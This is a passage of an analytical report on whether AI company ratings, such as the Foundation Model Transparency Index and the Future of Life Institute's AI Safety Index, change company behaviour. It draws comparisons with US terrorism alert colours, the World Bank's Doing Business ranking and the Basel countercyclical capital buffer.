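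The 2025 process had a similar effect. After the researchers sent out draft scores, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Some of this information bears directly on catastrophic risk. According to Wan and colleagues, an earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to secure their models' weights had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. Outsiders can now check these companies' claims, although the descriptions alone don't show that the measures would prevent theft.

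### Why they fell in 2025

The average for 2025 was 40.69, which some summaries give as 40. Companies became more secretive in some ways, but by less than the fall from 58 suggests.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. Without them, the overall average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the fall. The researchers also made the indicators stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had trained the model for.

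Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Those seven averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap is probably because open companies are more willing to write reports. Anthropic submitted no report but scored higher than Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all submitted one.

Stanford University (2025) reported that Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company. But Mistral submitted a report in 2024 and didn't in 2025, and the Mistral model being scored changed from one with public weights to one without. Mistral may have been just as open about its public models as before.

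Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Fewer companies described the stages of their models' training. IBM's score, however, rose to 95, at least 24 points more than in 2024, despite the stricter indicators.

The researchers could distinguish the retreat from the changes in method by scoring the 2024 reports, which are public, against the 2025 indicators. They could also publish an average for just the nine unchanged indicators, though that is a small number to rely on.

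### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute first published its index in December 2024. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, of the seven companies that appear in all three later editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
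| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| **Average** | **1.40** | **1.64** | **1.47** |
| *Reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The average hardly changed over the year. Two thirds of its rise in winter came from Z.ai and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute noted in the winter edition that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulations required, so the index is unlikely to have caused those practices. The rise may also reflect a change in the panel, which had gained two members, including a governance specialist from Beijing, though he was still on it when both companies' scores fell in 2026. Four reviewers served on all three panels, so the institute could check the effect of panel changes by recalculating the scores using only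 those reviewers' grades.

A steady score can also hide changes in conduct. In summer 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials that measured how much its models helped people with biological tasks, and for not training on users' data. By winter Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest risk assessment and started training on users' conversations by default. Its overall score nevertheless rose by 0.03, and its grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B. By summer 2026 no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

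Participation in the institute's survey is the clearest sign that companies pay attention to the index. Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed it for the winter 2025 edition, and the institute listed this as an improvement for both. Meta joined in 2026, but xAI dropped out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, so participation went from five of eight companies to five of nine.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part showed companies cared. He has an interest in saying so, and the article doesn't quote any company confirming it. Mistral disputed the rating, saying the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

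Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, going from an F to an A on this one would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07, which is as much as the seven companies gained on average over the year.

### Who published a whistleblowing policy

Whistleblowing policies are the best place to look for the index's influence, because the institute made a specific request and later checked what had happened. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies with a full public policy. The institute says OpenAI published it only after media reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so the policy isn't evidence of the index's influence. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too.

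In December 2025 the index reported that Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. By June 2026 Anthropic had published it, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs. One of the four companies had therefore followed the index's recommendation within a year.

New laws may also have encouraged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The European Union's Code of Practice lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as one way to make it available to workers. These rules can't fully explain Anthropic's decision, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced much the same pressure and didn't publish their policies. But Anthropic was already the highest-rated company and might have published its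 policy without either the index or the law. The sequence of request, promise and publication is consistent with the index having helped, but nobody can be confident of that unless Anthropic confirms it.

The index had a more certain effect in Google's case, where it gave outsiders more information about the company's policy. Google has not published its full policy, but it described the policy in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute published the answers. The institute rated the policy's quality at 5.6 out of 10, slightly above the 5.4 it gave OpenAI's public policy.

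Safety frameworks are weaker evidence. The institute credited xAI and Meta with publishing theirs in 2025, but in 2026 it noted that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Z.ai still had no published framework in 2026, although the institute had asked for one in every edition since summer 2025.

### Better conduct or better paperwork

A score can rise because the company has become safer, because it has disclosed something it was already doing, or because the index now measures things on which the company does better. Disclosing an existing practice is a real gain on a transparency index, which measures disclosure, but on a safety index it may only mean that earlier scores were too low.

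A company's whistleblowing policy can be much better than its conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 10 out of 10 for protecting employees who report violations of safety frameworks. But every company scored 0 both for measuring how well its whistleblowing system worked and for checking for retaliation after an investigation ended. Reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, like Meta's, were inconsistent with their policies.

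Index builders can tell new practices from newly disclosed ones by recording when a company started each practice and when it disclosed it. If a company announces in 2026 that it has tested models for sabotage since 2024, the builders should correct its 2024 score rather than show an improvement in 2026.

A company's choice of model can distort its score, much as the choice of patients distorted scores in heart surgery. In the transparency index, companies that submit reports choose their flagship model in consultation with the researchers. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so IBM probably had fewer trade secrets to protect than the companies with the largest models. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it. There is no sign that IBM chose its model to raise its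 score, but an index builder can remove the temptation to do so by setting a rule in advance, such as always scoring a company's most widely used model.

Companies can also decline to take part. Ten of the 23 developers that Wan and colleagues contacted in 2025 didn't participate and received no score. One argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Dropping companies that refuse to cooperate gives the worst ones a reason to refuse. The Future of Life Institute instead grades companies that refuse, using public evidence.

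### How an index could test its own influence

Researchers can ask companies directly whether an index influenced them. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Kogen (2022) of an index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviewees may exaggerate the index's influence or try to make themselves look good, but they can describe meetings and decisions that outsiders don't see.

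The staff of a safety index could also run an experiment. They could write 40 recommendations for the companies, publish a random 20 and keep the other 20 in a sealed file for six months. New laws and competition would affect both halves about equally, so if the companies adopted more of the published recommendations, that would be evidence that publishing them worked. The staff should leave urgent recommendations out of the experiment, because holding back advice about a serious danger would be irresponsible.

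One edition might not provide enough evidence. If companies adopted 8 of the published recommendations and 3 of the sealed ones, a gap at least that large in favour of the published half would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if the same gap appeared in a second edition.

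## Evidence from governments that use rankings and warning scales

Governments have used warning scales and rankings for decades, so there is much more evidence about them than about AI indices. Three well-studied cases turned out very differently. Few people acted on the American colour-coded terrorism alerts, but dozens of governments organised reforms around a World Bank ranking. Bank regulators have a gauge with a published formula for responding to it, but they often depart from the formula. There is almost no evidence that symbolic clocks affect policy.

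### Nine years of code yellow

The United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of September 11. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The attorney general set the level until February 2003, when the secretary of homeland security began setting it after consulting officials such as the directors of the FBI and the CIA.

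GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by Congress's audit agency, lists the criteria for setting the colour-coded threat level: how credible the threat information was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how serious the consequences could be. Officials had no rule for converting these criteria into a colour. They told GAO that the process was "inherently judgmental and subjective", and they had not written down their procedures.

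The system started at yellow. According to the Department of Homeland Security's list of changes, the national level rose to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and returned to yellow after 10 to 30 days each time. The five alerts lasted 93 days in total, less than 3% of the time the system was in use. Three later alerts covered only certain sectors: financial firms around New York and Washington in 2004, mass transit in 2005, and aviation in 2006, when flights from Britain were at red for three days.

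The national level never fell to blue or green. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the level went up more easily than it came down, and that lowering it was "institutionally difficult", according to the summary on Security Debrief. Jeh Johnson, a later secretary of homeland security, told VOA, "Once you elevate, it's difficult to de-escalate." Fear of blame probably explains much of this, since officials would have had to answer for lowering the level a week before an attack but risked very little by leaving it at yellow for years.

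The orange alerts ended, often because a holiday or anniversary had passed. The yellow level and the aviation alert had no such date attached. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed flights at orange more than four years after the plot that prompted the alert. IMD's AI Safety Clock, which has only moved towards midnight, may face a similar difficulty.

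### Why so few people acted

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) argues that the system failed because it gave people neither specific information nor a reason to trust it. The federal government could not order states, cities or businesses to take precautions, so it had to convince them that the precautions were worth the cost.

The model divides the chance of an attack, given an alert, by the number of possible targets. Suppose an alert means a 10% chance of an attack somewhere among 1,000 equally likely targets. Each target then has a 0.01% chance of being hit, so a precaution costing $100,000 is worth buying only if it would avert a loss of more than $1 billion. If the alert names ten targets, each has a 1% chance, and the threshold falls to $10 million. A nationwide alert therefore gives a small town almost no reason to spend money, even if its officials believe the alert.

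The designers had planned for agencies and local officials to spend the first year writing protocols for what they would do at each colour. Other work got in the way, and the agencies and officials never wrote them. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were still unsure which protective measures a red alert required.

In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current alert level, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Most federal agencies told GAO that they always operated at high security and had few extra measures to add. Their extra costs for the two orange alerts of spring 2003 came to less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year. Many agencies and states first learned of changes in the alert level from the news.

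The officials in charge also damaged trust in the system. In February 2003 they lowered the level to yellow, citing a review of intelligence and the end of the Hajj, among other reasons. But an anonymous official told reporters that the administration wanted room to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red. Later that year the department decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. But it raised the level for mass transit after the London bombings of July 2005, while saying it had no such evidence about the United States.

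By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the alerts might be political. Shapiro and Cohen cite research showing that President Bush's approval rating rose by about three points after terrorism warnings. The increase gave people a reason to suspect that someone had manipulated the alert level, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

People can lose trust in alerts even when the alerts are honest and accurate. If extra security persuades terrorists to call off an attack, the public sees an alert followed by no attack, as it would after a false alarm. A warning about AI that led companies to fix a problem in time would be just as hard to tell from a false alarm.

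The reviewers disagreed about how badly the system had failed. Shapiro and Cohen concluded that states and cities had come to ignore it. The task force agreed that it communicated poorly with the public, but told the Homeland Security Advisory Council that it had worked reasonably well for first responders, according to the council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Police forces and companies had written detailed plans for the different levels, and later alerts had become more specific. Both conclusions may be right if the system helped people make plans but its broad alerts rarely led anyone to carry out those plans.

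### A replacement that hardly anyone triggered

The task force recommended reducing the five levels to three, issuing alerts for specific places and industries, and explaining to the public afterwards what had happened to the threat. It also wanted any raised level to drop back automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

The government went further and abolished the colours in April 2011. *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (White House, 2011) explained that each alert would describe the threat, the government's response, how people could protect themselves, and when the alert would end. These rules dealt with most of the complaints about the old system.

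But by December 2015 the department had not issued any alerts. According to WGBH's *U.S. Will Launch New National Alert System for Terrorist Threats* (2015), Johnson said the bar was too high because an alert required a specific, credible threat. He added a third kind of notice, a bulletin about general trends, which the department has used since. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), issued in June, warned that the conflict with Iran had heightened the threat. It expired three months later.

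The criticism has since reversed. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) faulted the lack of a formal public warning by the second day. Although a strict threshold prevents false alarms, it leaves officials with nothing to announce when the evidence is worrying but vague. Much of the evidence about AI is of this kind, so an AI warning scale probably needs something like the bulletin, with an expiry date.

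### The ranking that governments wanted to climb

The World Bank's Doing Business report measured the time and money companies needed to deal with regulation, such as the number of days it took to start a business. From 2006 the Bank ranked every country it covered. Its staff had written that a single rank would create pressure to reform because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

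Many governments responded to the Doing Business rankings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* reports that Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20. In 2008 Albania asked the Bank to review a draft law protecting investors and passed it unanimously a month later. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms.

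These examples don't show how much the ranking added, since many governments were deregulating anyway. One test in *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) compared countries that had reform committees with countries that didn't. Between 2007 and 2014, those with committees made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Each reform also moved countries with committees up about one place, against about half a place for the others, so countries with committees seem to have chosen reforms for their effect on the ranking. But a government that badly wants to climb the ranking is more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the difference.

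Doshi and colleagues also looked for a change in 2006, using data on starting a business in 134 countries. The number of procedures, the days required, the cost and the minimum capital were all lower after 2006 than earlier levels and economic conditions would predict. But when the model allowed for a steady downward trend unrelated to the ranking, only the number of procedures and the cost still showed a break.

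The immediate effects were small, about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs. In the model, each year's figure depends partly on the previous year's, so the effects build up. If nothing else changed, procedures would eventually settle about 9% lower and costs about 15% lower. Both results are statistically borderline, because breaks of that size would appear by chance 6% or 7% of the time. The Bank also started ranking all the countries at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison. The study of American polluters had one, which makes it stronger evidence.

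The third test was an experiment with 150 investment professionals. Everyone saw the same four economic facts about India, which was described only as an emerging market. One group also saw a Doing Business rank of 30th, another saw a rank of 130th, and a control group saw no rank. All participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Difference in average answer |
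|---|---|
| Ranked 30th against ranked 130th | 1.13 points higher |
| No rank against ranked 130th | 0.98 points higher |
| Ranked 30th against no rank | 0.15 points higher (could easily be chance) |

A bad rank therefore put investors off, but a good one hardly attracted them. The penalty for a bad rank is less certain than it looks, because it shrank to about 0.6 points and became only borderline statistically significant when Doshi and colleagues adjusted for things such as the investors' experience and strategy. The participants also had very little other information and weren't risking any money. Still, the ranking could influence governments as long as they believed investors cared about it, and many governments said publicly that investors did. Serbia's prime minister said a better position would attract foreign and domestic investors.

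Governments often improved the law on paper. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared the Bank's measures with surveys of firms and found that formal rules were largely unrelated to how long things took in practice. Some firms in countries ranked poorly for construction permits got them faster than firms in better-ranked countries.

The ranking's influence also made it worth manipulating. In September 2021 the Bank ended Doing Business after finding irregularities in the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China had ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but should have ranked 85th. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were seeking China's support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's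 chief executive at the time, denied wrongdoing. The Bank's successor project, Business Ready, publishes scores by topic but no overall ranking.

The Bank had a conflict of interest because it was ranking its own shareholders. The people who run an AI index would have a similar conflict if they depended on the rated companies for money, access or unpublished data. As far as anyone knows, the Future of Life Institute's grades don't yet matter enough to attract pressure from the companies, but they might if a government began to award contracts based on them.

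### A gauge with a formula attached

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted banks to build up extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) during credit booms, so that they could keep lending in a downturn. Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) links this buffer to a gauge called the *credit-to-GDP gap*:

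gap = private credit as a percentage of GDP − its long-run trend

When the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide calls for no buffer. When it is 10 points or more, the guide calls for a buffer of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Between those points the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose households and businesses owe 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the buffer is 2.5% × (6 − 2)/8 = 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion in risk-weighted assets needs another $2.5 billion of capital. If it falls short, it faces limits on the dividends and bonuses it can pay. No AI index has a similar formula for working out what a particular authority should require of particular companies at each reading.

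The authority doesn't have to follow the formula. The ECB (2019), the euro area's central bank, calls this approach "guided discretion", in which officials start from the formula and then use other data and their own judgement.

Officials have used that discretion to set buffers both above and below the guide. In 2017 the Bank of England raised Britain's buffer to 1%, although British credit was so far below its trend that the guide was zero. Denmark, Ireland and Lithuania also introduced buffers while their gaps were negative. China kept its buffer at zero even though its gap reached about 30 points in 2016, three times the level at which the guide reaches its maximum. Hong Kong was closer to the intended model. Its guide was at the maximum, and the authorities phased in a buffer of 2.5% by January 2019.

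One reason to depart from the guide is that a long boom raises the trend. If credit climbs until the trend is 180% of GDP and then collapses to 150%, the gap is −30 points. Credit can then grow by 32 points of GDP before any buffer is due under the guide, unless the trend falls in the meantime. The Bank of England made a similar argument in 2017, saying that the trend put too much weight on the boom before 2008.

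The gap can also rise in a recession. If credit stays the same while GDP falls by 10%, a ratio of 150% becomes about 167%. The formula then produces a higher capital requirement when banks should be using up their buffers. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, the Bank of England cut its buffer to zero and Hong Kong halved its buffer from 2% to 1%. Both relied on judgement, and the Basel guidance had warned that the gap could mislead and that releasing the buffer would need other evidence.

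The credit-to-GDP gap has a fairly good record before banking crises, though it isn't necessarily the best indicator. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an analysis of the main criticisms, calls it a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises. *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* studied 34 countries and found that some other indicators, including some based on credit growth, anticipated crises within three years with fewer false signals than the gap. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that in the European Union a buffer based on the gap was not always the best way to cover banks' loan losses.

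The people who chose the gap and its thresholds had seen the earlier crises, so its success on those crises partly reflects hindsight. Still, they had dozens of banking crises to learn from, while anyone setting thresholds for AI catastrophes has no past cases, which is a reason to allow at least as much room for judgement.

### Clocks and official decisions

No study seems to have isolated the Doomsday Clock's effect on public opinion or policy, although the clock is almost eighty years old. Its keepers have moved it back in response to arms control treaties, but this is not evidence that the clock produced the treaties.

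No law appears to use the reading of an AI clock or composite risk index as a ground for action, and there is no clear example of a government citing one as its reason for a decision. This is only weak evidence that they have no influence, because most are less than three years old and officials don't always say what persuaded them. For example, a minister might read about the AI Safety Clock and ask for a briefing, and no official document would mention the clock.

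The closest case involves a transparency index rather than a risk index. A 2025 expert report on frontier AI, commissioned by California's governor, cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that developers disclose too little. The state's SB 53, passed that September, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and its supporters drew heavily on the report. But one of the index's creators was a lead writer of the report, so the creators may have had more influence than the index itself.

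Researchers could test the effect of a clock much as Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of a rank. They could give one group of legislative staff the evidence behind the AI Safety Clock, give a similar group the same evidence plus the clock's reading of 18 minutes, and ask both how much they would spend on AI oversight. Any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the reading.

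### Alarm and resignation

Experiments in other fields give some guidance on whether alarming messages lead people to act or give up. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from studies of frightening messages, many of them about health. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the median person who saw a message would score higher than about 61% of those who did not. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the analysis found no conditions in which they backfired.

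A later experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), gives more reason for caution. It tested eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media more than any other intervention, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for planting real trees.

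These results could explain why clocks get a lot of attention but produce little visible action. People can easily share a clock reading, but it includes no guidance on what else to do. The comparison is loose because the participants were mostly members of the public making small personal choices, while AI indices are mainly for officials and boards with staff, budgets and legal powers. Nobody seems to have tested whether an alarming AI index makes officials or board members more active or more fatalistic.

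### Which features seem to matter

The table compares the three cases with the AI Safety Clock.

| | Named action | Who has to act | What they lose by ignoring it | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism colours | None agreed for states, businesses or the public | Federal agencies; everyone else could choose | Very little | Almost unlimited in setting the level |
| Doing Business | Cutting the delays and costs that the Bank measured | No one, though many governments set up committees | Reputation and, they believed, investment | Little in the formula, but staff could alter the data |
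| Credit-to-GDP gap | A capital buffer of 0 to 2.5% | The national regulator, then the banks | Banks face limits on dividends and bonuses | Wide, with the guide as a starting point |
| AI Safety Clock | None | No one | Nothing | Almost unlimited in setting the minutes |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the terrorism colours lacked almost all of them. A comparison with France helps a little, because its Vigipirate plan also used colours but required specific measures at each level, such as extra checks at government buildings. According to Shapiro and Cohen, when France raised its level to red after the London bombings, more gendarmes appeared at train stations. France's central government could order this directly, but the US federal government could not, so a list of actions alone might not have fixed the American system.

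Doing Business shows that a ranking with no legal force can change behaviour if those it ranks have enough to lose. That is encouraging for the AI company ratings, which also have no legal force. But governments could see which changes would raise their rank, and made them whether or not businesses benefited. A high-stakes ranking seems safest when the organisation that runs it is independent of those it ranks and measures results as well as documents.

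Regulators can combine a rule with judgement, as they do with the credit gap. Because the formula is public, anyone can use it to calculate the buffer, compare the result with the buffer the regulator chose and ask for an explanation. An AI regulator could similarly publish how many weeks of outside testing a new model needs at each level of measured hacking ability. It could keep the power to require more or less testing, but would have to give its reasons within a month whenever it did so.
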